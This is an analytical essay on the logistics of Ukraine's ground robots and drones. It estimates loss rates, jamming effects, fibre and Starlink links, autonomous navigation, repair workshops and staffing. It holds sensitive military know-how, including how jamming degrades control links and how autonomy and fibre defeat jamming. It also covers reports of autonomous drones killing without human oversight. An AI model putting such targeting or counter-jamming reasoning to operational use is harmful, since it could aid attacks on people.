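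With one relay, the force would make 1,800 trips a day instead of 1,000. At the same risk per trip, it would lose 90 robots instead of 50 and deliver a fifth less.

The force could cut the burden by sending diesel to the relay, since each onward trip needs only 3 kg, but it would then have to run generators inside the kill zone, where they would draw attacks. It could also skip the relay and give each robot a second battery pack. The extra pack displaces 50 kg of cargo, so 1,000 trips would deliver 150 tonnes and lose about 98 robots. In this calculation the second pack does slightly worse than the relay, but nobody would have to handle cargo within range of enemy drones, so a commander might well prefer it.

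Replacement robots are easier to move forward than other supplies, such as spare parts, batteries and ammunition, because they can drive themselves and carry a load.

### Mud, craters and mines

Deep mud drains batteries and prevents some robots from making the trip at all. The company commander Liuksikov interviewed described a "zoo" of robots, some better in dry weather and others in rain, summer heat or frost. A unit that works all year therefore has to keep several types, and some of them will be unsuitable on any given day. If a third of the example force's robots could not operate in mud, a wet week would cut its deliveries from 200 tonnes a day to about 133.

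A robot stuck in a crater has no driver to dig or push it out. It may also overturn, which Euromaidan Press lists among the risks of evacuating casualties by robot. Perch said his brigade often can't bring its robots back. Getting stuck can therefore mean losing the robot, even if the enemy never hits it.

Designers can solve some of these problems. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* describes an amphibious robot that carried supplies 40 km over land and water on its first front-line mission. Such a robot can avoid bridges, which are obvious targets, but not mines on the banks.

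Drones can lay mines far behind the front line, so mines now appear on routes that were clear the day before. Russian crews also use "sleeper" drones, which lie beside a road and attack when a vehicle approaches. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports this on Ukrainian supply lines around Kostyantynivka, in the Donetsk region.

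A larger force would also run out of usable tracks. If the example force spreads its trips over 20 tracks, each carries 50 robots out and 50 back every day, or one every 14 minutes. A force 100 times as large on the same tracks would send a robot past every nine seconds, day and night. One wreck in a narrow place would hold up hundreds of machines, and an enemy could find them with little reconnaissance. Such a force would have to spread over a much longer front or use bigger vehicles.

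### Attacks on supply routes

Drones can also reach the trucks behind the robots. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in January 2026 Russian drones attacked vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, up to 100 km behind the line. Russian crews had fitted cheap drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which let them steer far beyond normal radio range. SpaceX blocked those terminals on 1 February, which reduced the range of the attacks, but they continued closer to the front.

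Russia also attacks the railways. Ukraine's deputy prime minister said in November 2025 that Russia had struck them 800 times since January and damaged 3,000 pieces of infrastructure. That month the railway operator temporarily suspended services to Slovyansk and Kramatorsk, the main cities still under Ukrainian control in the Donetsk region.

If the example force lost one 10-tonne truck on the way to the launch points, it would lose twice as much cargo as it loses with its robots in a day. Even a force with excellent robots can therefore run short of supplies if it can't protect a few dozen truck journeys.

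Russia also targets the machines that carry supplies over the last stretch. Its Rubikon drone centre went after ground robots and heavy bomber drones in the summer and autumn of 2025, after Ukrainian troops in isolated positions came to depend on them. The Institute for the Study of War judges that the wider campaign against supplies likely helped Russia advance near Pokrovsk and later near Hulyaipole. Perch said that Russian crews launch interceptor drones as soon as they hear one of his bombers, so his pilots vary the bombers' height to avoid them.

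Ukraine also attacks Russian ground robots, and Ukrainian officials say this is forcing Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs, Vivdych reports. The officials have an interest in saying so, but an army that loses robots faster than it can replace them would probably do this.

The officers in Small Wars Journal recommend storing supplies at the front in advance. At 10 kg per soldier per day, one 200 kg robot load supplies five soldiers for four days, so they can wait out several failed deliveries. The same load would last an armed robot nearly a week, but the robot can't use it unless a person or another machine is there to change its battery and load its gun.

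## Keeping control when radio and satellite links are jammed

Drivers kilometres away steer most of Ukraine's ground robots using video from the robots' cameras. If the video stops, the delivery usually stops, even if the robot has a full battery and a clear track. Bidochko lists broken communications, mines and FPV drones among the things that frequently destroy ground robots. The example force has about 250 robots out at any moment, so it needs about 250 working video links where an enemy is trying to break them.

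### Why video is the hard part

A control link carries commands to the machine and video back. The commands take a few kilobits per second and the video around three megabits, roughly a thousand times as much. Drivers can cope with short gaps at low speed, but a robot at 5 km/h still moves about four metres during a three-second freeze, which may be enough to put a wheel in a crater. An FPV drone at 100 km/h moves more than 80 metres in that time, and its pilot has probably lost the target.

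In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the most data that a noisy link can carry:

maximum data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)

A jammer that makes noise 100 times stronger can cut a link's maximum data rate from 3 megabits per second to about 43 kilobits per second. This example assumes that signal and noise were equally strong before the jamming, and that the link's bandwidth (the width of the slice of radio spectrum it occupies) stays the same. The lower rate is far too little for video but enough for commands. A machine that needs only short messages can therefore keep working through jamming that would cut off a remote driver's video.

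### Distance, terrain and crowding

In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer transmitting at the same power, the jammer's signal reaches it 100 times as strong as the pilot's. Links therefore tend to fail near the target, where the enemy keeps its jammers, and a modest signal booster doesn't fix that. Directional antennas help, and so do radios that hop between channels, which force the jammer to spread its power.

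Ground robots have a further problem, because hills and the curve of the Earth get in the way. Over perfectly smooth ground, two antennas can reach each other up to a distance of about

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A robot's antenna one metre up and a ten-metre mast at the driver's end give 17 km. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a control distance of up to 20 km for the TerMIT robot, which would take a mast of about 15 metres. Real ground has ridges, woods and ruined buildings, so a robot may have a good link on a hilltop and none in the next ravine. Unfortunately the ravine is often where the driver wants it, because drones are less likely to spot it there. FPV pilots have a similar problem when they dive, since the drone can drop behind a tree line just before it hits.

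Nearby video links also interfere with one another unless each has its own slice of spectrum. Suppose a stretch of front has room for 20 links. If the example force uses 20 tracks, each track has about 12 robots on it at any moment. Their links fit if FPV pilots, reconnaissance crews and the enemy leave enough spectrum free, which they often won't.

A force 100 times as large would have about 1,250 robots on each track. Phone networks serve crowds like this with many low-powered masts. Each mast covers a small area, so masts a few kilometres apart can reuse the same slices. In a kill zone, someone would have to put up those masts and keep replacing them.

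### Direct radio, relay drones and fibre

The table compares the four main links. The fibre ranges come from Molloy's study for the Australian Army, and most other entries are rough public estimates.

| Link | Reach | Video capacity | Cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Up to about 20 km for a ground robot, often much less | One stream per machine, in shared spectrum | Hundreds of dollars per machine | Jamming, hills, crowding |
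| Relay drone | Tens of km | A few streams | Thousands of dollars per relay | The enemy shoots down the relay; flat battery; jamming |
| Starlink | Anywhere with open sky and service | Several streams per terminal | Hundreds of dollars per terminal, plus a monthly fee | Outages, trees overhead, the supplier's decisions, jamming |
| Optical fibre | 15–25 km; 40–50 km in some reports | Far more than one camera needs | One to several hundred dollars per flight | Snags and breaks |

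A relay drone can pass a signal over terrain that would otherwise block it. From 300 metres up, it could in principle reach a robot 75 km away. But a small quadcopter that flies for 35 minutes would need 11 flights to cover one six-hour supply trip. The relay also uses spectrum twice, to receive and to retransmit, and if it goes down, every robot that depends on it loses its link. A drone on a power cable can stay up much longer and still has a horizon of about 45 km, but it stays in one place, so an enemy who finds it once can find it again.

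Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. Euromaidan Press reported that Denys Perch's brigade still has no counter to them, and that Russia eventually used them to retake most of the territory Ukraine had occupied in the Kursk region. Fibre also works behind hills and takes up no spectrum, so it would be useful even against an enemy with no jammers.

The main drawback of fibre-optic control is weight. A fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick, including its coating, weighs about 70 grams per kilometre. Without the spool, 10 km of fibre weighs 0.7 kg, 20 km weighs 1.4 kg and 40 km weighs 2.8 kg. A typical FPV drone weighs 3 to 4 kg with its battery and explosive charge, so the drones that reach 40 or 50 km are presumably bigger or carry much smaller charges.

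Longer flights also give the fibre more chances to snag. If it has a 2% chance of breaking on each kilometre, 82% of drones would stay connected for 10 km, 67% for 20 km and 45% for 40 km. The 2% is a guess, and the true figure must be much higher over woodland than over open fields.

A ground robot can easily carry enough optical fibre for a 30 km round trip, since the fibre weighs about 2 kg, against 200 kg of cargo. But the fibre would lie along a track that other robots drive over and the enemy shells, where it could be cut, and the robot would have to keep unreeling it on the way home. If the whole example force used fibre, it would lay 30,000 km a day, or about 11 million km a year, and factories may not be able to supply that much. Fibre makes more sense on the few most heavily jammed kilometres, or as a backup.

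### Depending on one satellite network

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, solves the horizon problem by relaying signals through satellites about 550 km up. At that height, the signal's travel time adds only a few thousandths of a second in each direction. A traditional communications satellite, at 36,000 km, adds about half a second to the time between a driver sending a command and seeing its effect.

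In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu attributes the success of Ukraine's explosive speedboats to satellite links rather than to the boats, which a small workshop could build. A boat with a one-metre antenna passes out of radio line of sight of a 30-metre mast after about 27 km, but the run from Odesa to Sevastopol is about 280 km, or around five hours at 30 knots. Satellite links let operators steer the whole way and choose targets on arrival, years before software could do either.

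The network has much less capacity for uploads than for downloads because SpaceX designed it for home users, who mostly download. A standard terminal uploads perhaps 10 to 20 megabits per second, enough for three to six cameras. SpaceX's published comparisons imply that each V2 Mini, the main satellite type in 2025, can receive about 7 gigabits per second from the ground and send down nearly 100. The example force's 250 video streams would use about a tenth of one satellite's uplink. A force 100 times as large would need 75 gigabits per second, the entire uplink of 11 satellites, and would have to share them with everyone else in the region. SpaceX plans more than 20 times as much uplink on its next generation of satellites, so this limit will probably ease.

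The whole network can also fail. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it had failed along the entire front. A shorter outage followed in September. If the example force had depended on Starlink during the July outage, 250 robots would have stopped where they were and about 100 others could not have set out. If the danger depends on time spent in the kill zone, the delay would have raised the stranded robots' risk of loss from 5% to about 7%, or five extra losses. A force can absorb that, but an outage that lasted for days, or that an enemy knew about in advance, would be much worse.

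SpaceX can also switch Starlink off. In February 2025 American negotiators reportedly raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access while pressing for a minerals deal. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, denied this. A year later SpaceX blocked the terminals on Russian drones, and Ukraine had to put its own terminals on an approved list to keep them working. Russia is now trying to build an alternative, and Britain has sanctioned five companies involved in developing it.

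A country's ability to fight with robots controlled by satellite depends partly on whose satellites they use. The United States has a strong position in satellite communications, and China is building large networks of its own. Most other countries would need a foreign company's permission to fight this way.

Satellite links can be jammed, but this is harder than jamming ordinary radio because the terminal aims a narrow beam at the sky and picks up little from the sides. Ukrainian units near Kharkiv lost service during a Russian offensive in May 2024, and Ukraine's digital minister blamed new Russian jamming. Since mid-2026 Russia has reportedly fielded more satellite jamming systems, but it is unclear how often they succeed.

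### What software can do without a link

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the communications link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed machines share. It proposes machines that take a goal and work out how to achieve it on their own. Software has so far taken over only parts of that job, and automation of some parts is much more advanced than others.

A machine without satellite navigation can hold a course by estimating its position from its own movements, but the error builds up. If it grows by 2% of the distance travelled, a robot is 300 metres off after 15 km, too far to find a dugout. The software has to correct the estimate by comparing what the cameras see with stored images. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian drones do this on short flights and long-range strikes. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones of this kind, told the outlet that about 35 other pieces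 have to work besides image matching. Snow can also confuse software whose training images showed bare ground.

Steering the final approach is the most mature function of onboard software. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that such software has largely solved the jamming problem for FPV drones, because they can complete an attack after losing contact. The longer-range drones that gained this software in 2026 have hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. According to The Decoder, a guidance module costs $50 to $100, so fitting one to each of the 9,000 drones Ukraine uses daily would cost at most $900,000 a day.

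Even a few hundred metres of autonomy make a drone harder to stop by jamming. A jammer needs 100 times as much power to drown out the pilot's signal to a drone 1 km away as to one 100 metres away. If the drone can fly the last kilometre alone, the defender has to jam it before then, which takes bigger equipment that is easier to find.

Camera quality limits the distance at which onboard software can recognise a target. In a 640-pixel image that covers 60 degrees, a vehicle three metres wide spans about four pixels at 500 metres and two at a kilometre. A programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across. The Decoder reports an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, which presumably requires sharper cameras or a narrower view. Good thermal cameras are expensive to put on a single-use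 weapon.

Autonomous ground driving has improved quickly. In October 2026 a robot from the Khartiia corps drove 93% of a 20 km supply route near Kharkiv by itself, and its operator took over for the other 1.4 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Another system had already travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The robot used its cameras to recognise the road and obstacles as it drove.

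If the example force's robots did as well, drivers would need video for about 2 km of each 30 km trip. The force would then need about 18 video links at once instead of 250, and a force 100 times as large would need about 5 gigabits per second instead of 75. A single satellite's uplink could carry 5 gigabits per second.

But the 1.4 km where the robot needs help might lie in a ravine with no signal or beside a Russian jammer. The scan also goes out of date when a shell makes a new crater or a drone lays mines, and somebody has to send the scanner through again. One run on a prepared route is weak evidence of how often these problems would occur.

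Software can also control a robot when its link drops. With the AI KIT, a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore, a ground robot either continues along its route or returns to base, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026). Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, cited a regiment commander's statistics that the module had helped save more than 30% of the robots, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). If the module cut the example force's losses by 30%, the force would lose 35 robots a day instead of 50, saving about $360,000 daily.

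The 30% figure came from the seller, and I would be cautious about it even from a neutral party. Tencore had delivered just over 20 kits by then, so 30% may amount to half a dozen robots.

### The 17-hour route

Tencore held its best-known demonstration in late August 2026 with Ukraine's 429th Achilles Brigade. TerMIT robots fitted with the AI KIT followed a front-line route that took 17 hours, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off-road, the software looks for a passable route or the tracks of other vehicles. It needs to judge whether an object such as a fallen tree or a wrecked car blocks the way, but it doesn't need to identify the object. It uses a thermal camera at night and in bad weather.

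This account comes from the manufacturer, Tencore, which calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in November Tencore had described its first combat mission only as "maybe" the first and had named no unit. The published details omit the length of the route, the cargo and how often an operator stepped in.

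Seventeen hours is also not necessarily impressive. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the TerMIT an operating time of up to 12 hours and a range of 20 km on two batteries. If the robots got no fresh batteries, they averaged at most about 1.2 km/h and probably stood still for part of the time. Stopping may well have been sensible, since a stationary robot uses little power and is harder to spot.

In December, Tencore told Militarnyi that it was still working on robots that keep moving without operator input, communications or satellite navigation, and that most of the missions its customers had requested depended on this. Three weeks earlier, Militarnyi had reported that the module already let robots carry out missions without communications or navigation. Both statements could be true if the robot can follow a short set of programmed instructions after losing its link but can't yet finish most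 missions that way.

### How much of the force is autonomous

By a rough public estimate, at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, though the figure depends heavily on the definition. If terminal guidance counts as autonomy, autonomous systems already made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone orders in 2024, and their share must be far higher now. The share is close to zero if a system has to find, choose and attack targets without a person.

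Even specialists are inconsistent about the strict definition. CSIS writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later in the same paper says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. If confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported case. It took two years to become public, so there may be others.

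Tencore's orders allow a rough check for ground robots. The company has delivered about 20 kits and scheduled another 210, enough to equip about 1% of the 22,000 robots that Ukraine had contracted for by late July. Other companies make similar software, so the true share is probably higher.

Autonomy could spread beyond these levels, and the 1% figure for 2026 will probably go out of date. Terminal guidance went from rare to common in about two years, and in April 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that he expected both armies to increase their use of full autonomy over the following 18 months.

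### What machines that steer themselves still need

A robot that drives itself still needs new orders during a trip, because the soldiers it was going to supply may have moved or a bridge on its route may have collapsed. A robot that exchanges 10 kilobytes with its headquarters every ten minutes uses 360 kilobytes on a six-hour trip, while continuous video would use about 8 gigabytes, over 20,000 times as much. The messages are so short that they can wait for a gap in the jamming or go by a slower route.

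The force also needs a way to collect the information that goes into those messages. CSIS describes a second layer of software above the individual machines, which combines reports, assigns tasks, keeps drones from colliding and tracks which ones belong to whom. Ukraine's DELTA system already does some of this. Larger and more autonomous forces depend more on this layer, so jamming can still leave thousands of robots working from outdated information even when it no longer stops individual robots.

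Identifying friends is harder, because both armies use many of the same vehicles and try to hide them. Suppose that 9,000 autonomous drones a day hunted for their own targets, that 5% of them came across their own side first, and that the software mistook a friend for an enemy one time in ten. They would attack their own side 45 times a day. A friendly vehicle could broadcast a coded signal to identify itself, but the enemy could jam the signal or use it to find the vehicle.

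Recognition software is improving, but such mistakes are still likely. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. After a Ukrainian drone attack on its air bases, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse the software. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company that works with Ukraine, said his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that its next version would match the best pilots. He was describing his own product, but progress in image recognition elsewhere makes his prediction believable.

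The ability to recall a robot matters most when it is a weapon. A supply robot that checks for messages every ten minutes may drive about 800 metres before it receives a cancellation, which is a minor problem. An FPV drone at 100 km/h would travel nearly 17 km in that time, further than many such drones fly in a whole mission, so it effectively cannot be recalled after launch unless the link works throughout the flight. Commanders can reduce the danger by restricting these drones to areas and times in which they expect no friendly troops or civilians. This is easier along a static front than in an advance, when commanders may not know exactly where their own soldiers are.

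## Repair, spare parts and the people behind each machine

Software that keeps a robot moving through jamming cannot repair a burnt-out motor. If robots in the example force break down after an average of four days' work, 250 need repair every day, five times as many as the force loses.

### Availability

Availability is the share of surviving machines that are fit for use at a given moment. Over a long period it works out as

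availability = time working ÷ (time working + time out of use)

Suppose a robot works for four days between failures and then spends 2.7 days out of use while a crew tows it to a workshop, waits for a part and fits it. The robot is available for 4 of every 6.7 days, or about 60% of the time. If each working robot makes one trip a day, the force needs about 1,670 robots to make 1,000 trips a day. If repairs took one day instead of 2.7, availability would rise to 80% and 1,250 robots would be enough.

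Both times are assumptions, because Ukraine publishes how many missions its robots complete but not how many robots are waiting for repair. The TerMIT made 18 trips in a month, which happens to match 60%, but repairs may explain little of its idle time.

Cutting the time that failed robots are out of use to one day frees about 420 robots, a one-time saving of $10 million, or a little over eight days of spending on replacing lost robots. Having workshops at all saves much more. Without them, the force would have to replace the 250 robots that fail each day as well as the 50 it loses, and its daily replacement bill would rise from $1.2 million to $7.2 million. In a year it would need about 110,000 replacements, five times as many robots as Ukraine had contracted for by late July 2026.

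A working robot can also sit idle while its batteries charge. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, soldiers of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanized Brigade describe spending hours charging their few batteries while delivery requests pile up.

### Workshops near the front

The Da Vinci Wolves, a Ukrainian assault battalion, keep dozens of robots in their workshop, some damaged and some already stripped for parts. 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно и еще 70 тысяч на доработки* (2026) describes a mechanic moving a motor from one tracked robot to another of the same model. Mechanics sometimes take parts from two or three robots to restore another, because new parts arrive slowly and the unit needs the machine immediately. Sending a robot back to its maker can take weeks.

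The Khartiia unit's mechanics sound more optimistic. The League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* reports that about a dozen soldiers repair and adapt robots every day in a hidden workshop near the city. One of them said that about 90% of a robot's components survive a hit that stops it, and that the unit sometimes has the robot working again the same day. Both workshops could be right, because a robot with 90% of its parts intact still won't run if the broken parts include a motor controller that nobody has in stock, and the quickest way to get a controller is to take one from another broken robot.

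Stripping broken robots for parts loses the force usable machines when a parts shortage makes mechanics strip robots that need only a small repair, but not when the robots were beyond repair anyway. If a tenth of the example force's 250 daily failures each led mechanics to strip two repairable robots, the force would scrap 50 a day in its own workshops, as many as it loses on the road.

Having many types of robot makes the shortage worse. One of the Wolves' mechanics recalled a robot that took nearly every size of spanner to dismantle, and an Azov officer interviewed by 24 Канал in June called the mix of types arriving at the front a zoo. Suppose a workshop fits 25 motors a week. To be fairly sure of not running out, it needs about 35 in stock if all its robots use the same motor, but about 57 in total if they are split evenly among ten models, each with its own motor. The total is higher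 because demand for each type of motor is harder to predict.

The robot company commander Liuksikov interviewed expected radios to be standardized first, because there are few types, followed by software and control electronics. He expected battery connectors, motors, wheels and tracks to take longest. Several to several dozen new robots enter the market every six months, and each new manufacturer makes agreement on standards harder. But this competition has also produced better robots, so a government that imposed one model early might have had plenty of spare parts but poor robots.

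New robots also need work before their first trip. The Wolves test each one, then add a Starlink terminal, extra cameras or thermal imaging for night driving, and sometimes armour or new control electronics. This adds 60,000 to 70,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,500) per robot, not counting extra batteries. The example force would pay about $75,000 a day to prepare 50 new robots, a small sum beside the price of the robots. But if each robot takes a technician eight hours, the work would occupy 50 technicians each day.

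Radios and software have to change as the enemy's jamming changes, and requirements at the front shift about every two months. Few robots last long enough to need a second refit, since only about 16% survive two months at 0.6 trips a day and a 5% loss rate per trip. Most changes can therefore reach the fleet through new robots, provided they aren't stored for months before use.

Fibre-optic drones leave kilometres of glass fibre on the ground. It winds around wheels and tracks and often disables robots, which adds to the workshops' load. A robot stuck in mud can burn out its motors trying to drive out.

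Some workshops now serve many units. In ArmyInform's *Masters of ground drones* (2026), the Alter Ego battalion of the 93rd Mechanized Brigade says dozens of units come to it in the Donetsk region for training, set-up or repair. Its engineers also advise units that want their own workshops. Aerial drones have a similar network, and 112.ua's *Ukraine Establishes Frontline Drone Repair Shops in Every Combat Unit* reports a repair laboratory in each unit of the National Guard. Russia also repairs drones in the combat zone. In September 2026 the pro-government newspaper Izvestia visited a base there where Russian technicians had reportedly returned thousands of quadcopters to service, including captured Ukrainian ones.

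Printing parts on site could shorten the wait for them. In *Forward Fabrication*, US Army captain Harden-Ploeger (2026) proposes containers equipped with 3D printers, machine tools and machines that turn plastic waste into printing material. He argues that units in Ukraine often treat drones as disposable only because they lack the materials to repair them. That may be true of reconnaissance drones, but FPV drones are disposable by design. A printer can make a housing, a bracket or a pulley in a few hours, but it cannot make motors, battery cells or circuit boards, which are the parts most likely to strand a robot when they fail.

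### Fetching broken robots

Damaged robots must be retrieved before a workshop can repair them, which can put soldiers at risk. The commander of NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot unit, considers it unacceptable to risk a person's life to retrieve a robot. His unit sends another robot or a special recovery module when it can, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Other units have less choice, and soldiers of the 33rd Brigade walk several kilometres under threat from FPV drones when a robot gets stuck or its battery dies. An Azov soldier told 24 Канал that retrieving robots was his job, and that he had pulled them out of a river and from under rubble.

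*A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg* (Vivdych, 2026) describes LOKO, a robot that tows broken robots home. Its maker says it has been tested in combat. If the rescuer has a 5% chance of being destroyed during a tow, the expected loss is $1,200 for a chance to recover a machine worth up to $24,000. At the loss rates around Kupiansk, the expected loss would rise to $6,000 to $8,000, but towing would still make financial sense wherever the broken robot is worth repairing. A unit short of robots may still prefer to use the rescuer to carry 200 kg of ammunition.

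Luck sometimes helps recover a stuck robot. In *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, Mukhina (2026) reports that two local people on bicycles stopped and hauled one out with a rope.

### The robot that held a position for 45 days

The strongest evidence that a robot can replace soldiers in a trench is the 45-day mission of NC13's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Its servicing routine is also one of the few described publicly. Every two days the crew pulled the robot back to a point 4 km behind the front, cleaned the gun, reloaded it and charged the batteries, all within four hours, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which relays a report in The Telegraph.

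At 5 km/h, the drive takes about 50 minutes each way, so the robot would have been away for nearly six hours out of every 48 and available about 88% of the time. Over 22 services, the position would have had no robot for roughly five of the 45 days.

Other accounts from the same unit differ. According to Defence Leaders, the commander told the robot's maker that the robot drove out each day and withdrew to cover each evening, which would leave the position without its gun for perhaps half the time. Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days* quotes the Third Army Corps as saying the robot "went on combat duty" for 45 consecutive days, which fits either version.

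Sources disagree about the year of the mission. The head of the company that makes the robot told 24 Канал that it took place in the summer of 2024. But the commander told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that his team worked on supply and evacuation until the summer of 2025 and turned to strike missions afterwards. The summer of 2025 is more likely, since a corps spokesperson also gave that date. All of these accounts come from the brigade, its corps or the manufacturer.

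The robot also had outside support. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), the corps spokesperson says aerial drones watched the area continuously and alerted an operator about 10 km away, who then fired the gun. The maker adds that the machine-gun fire pinned Russian soldiers down, and that grenade launchers or FPV drones then completed the attack.

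The commander estimated that the robot replaced three to six soldiers. Keeping it in action around the clock would take at least three operators on eight-hour shifts, plus perhaps three technicians. Infantry would have needed the reconnaissance crews' protection too. So the mission probably used about as many people as it replaced, but they worked kilometres from the position instead of in it, which is a very good exchange for an army that struggles to find infantry.

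The robot was never hit, which is impressive but may not be typical. If a robot in such a position had a 5% chance of being destroyed each day, only one in ten would last 45 days, and the army would be unlikely to publicize the other nine. Holding 100 positions this way would take at least 200 robots, so that each position had a second robot to take over while the first was in the workshop, plus replacements for losses.

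### Counting the people

The example force makes 1,000 six-hour trips a day. With one operator per robot, that takes 6,000 operator-hours, or 750 operators working eight-hour shifts. If the robots drove as slowly as the Bizon that took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier, the force would need 1,875 operators.

Operators are only part of the staff. Ukraine's 110th Brigade has advertised for mechanics and specialists in electronics, communications and control systems as well as ground robot operators (Ukrainian Land Forces, *The 1st Recruitment Center is urgently looking for ground robotic system operators*). The table gives staffing estimates for the example force, assuming six hours of work per repair and half an hour to launch and receive each robot.

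| Job | Work per day | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,000 trips of 6 hours | 750 |
| Mechanics and electronics technicians | 250 repairs of 6 hours; preparing 50 new robots for 8 hours each | 240 |
| Loaders and battery handlers | 400 hours moving cargo between vehicles; 500 hours launching and receiving robots | 110 |
| Planners and communications staff | 25 on duty day and night | 75 |
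| Total | | About 1,175 |

Leave, illness and rest days would raise the total to perhaps 1,650, or about one person for each robot the force owns.

Andrii Fonta, chief engineer of Ukraine's Alter Ego battalion, gave a far higher number in an interview with LB.ua (2026), saying that keeping one robot system working takes thirty people. At that rate, the example force would need 50,000 people, the strength of ten or more brigades. Ukraine makes as many trips a day as the example force and can hardly be using that many people. Fonta was probably counting everyone who contributes to a mission, including many who also work on other robots. Still, the gap suggests that the table may leave out a lot of people, such as the drone crews who watch the route.

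Training limits how fast these numbers can grow. New operators from civilian life need up to six weeks of training. Officials told Washington Technology that ground robots are much harder to operate than aerial drones because they face far more obstacles, so a drone pilot can't simply switch over. One Ukrainian school for ground-robot crews trained about 1,200 people in a year, including 257 soldiers on its advanced course, according to Vector. Another 120 soldiers signed up in the first two months of the following year. At that rate, 60 a month, the school would need more than a year to train the example force's 750 operators. The 3rd Assault Brigade's school, described in Censor.NET's interview *Viktor Pavlov*, had an eight-month waiting list, too few instructors and no state funding.

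Engineers may be even scarcer. Vector's interviewee said that every combat unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders and network engineers, but that nobody in Ukraine was systematically training engineers for this work.

A force 100 times as large would need 75,000 operators at one per robot. Training them within a year in six-week courses, with eight students per instructor, would take about 1,100 instructors. A large army could find that many if it started early. A government that kept its robots secret until the day of the attack would also have to train the operators in secret.

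### One person, several machines

Software can change this part of the estimate more than any other. The Khartiia robot that drove 93% of its route alone needed its operator for the other 7%. If every robot in the example force did as well, and one operator watched five, two or more would need help at the same moment about 4% of the time. With ten robots per operator, this would rise to 15%. Each time it happened, at least one robot would have to wait in the kill zone until the operator was free.

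A shared control room works better, because any free operator can help the next robot that needs it. With 250 robots out, an average of 17 or 18 would need help at any moment, and 30 operators on duty would nearly always be enough. Three shifts would need 90 operators instead of 750. These numbers hold only if the robots run into problems independently of one another. If a new jammer stopped a fifth of them at once, 50 would need help and 20 would have to wait.

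Self-driving taxis already operate with few remote staff per car. By rough public figures, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars in early 2026. Its cars drive on mapped roads with good phone coverage and, unlike military robots, don't face enemy fire.

Military practice is further behind. The Da Vinci Wolves said that some systems already do part of the operator's work, but that a person still has to watch the robot move. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*, the American company Overland AI reported that soldiers in a 2026 exercise learned within hours to plan missions and direct several vehicles. That is encouraging about the controls, but it is little evidence of how many vehicles a person could manage under fire.

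Cutting operators from 750 to 90, with the same allowance for leave, reduces the example force's staff from about 1,650 to 720. Removing the remaining operators would cut staff by only about 125 more. The force would still need its mechanics, loaders and planners, because better driving software doesn't do their work. A force 100 times the size would still need about 70,000 people, more of them in workshops than in any other kind of work.

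In a War on the Rocks essay calling for a plan to sustain uncrewed systems, US Navy officer Nick Johnson reports that Waymo employs nearly 1,700 engineers and technicians for roughly 1,500 driverless cars, or 1.1 per car. He argues that automation redistributes labor rather than erasing it. The ratio probably overstates what a mature fleet needs, because some of those engineers must be developing software that would serve 100,000 cars as easily as 1,500. It is also lower than the ratio for ordinary taxis, since running 1,500 of them for two shifts a day takes 3,000 drivers, not counting mechanics.

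### Do uncrewed forces need less support?

Johnson calls it a persistent myth that uncrewed systems need less support. He applies this only to the long-range, sensor-heavy machines that a war in the Pacific would require. He concedes that modular parts and cheap, attritable designs can reduce major repairs on smaller machines, but says that having more of them means more routine maintenance for the units that use them.

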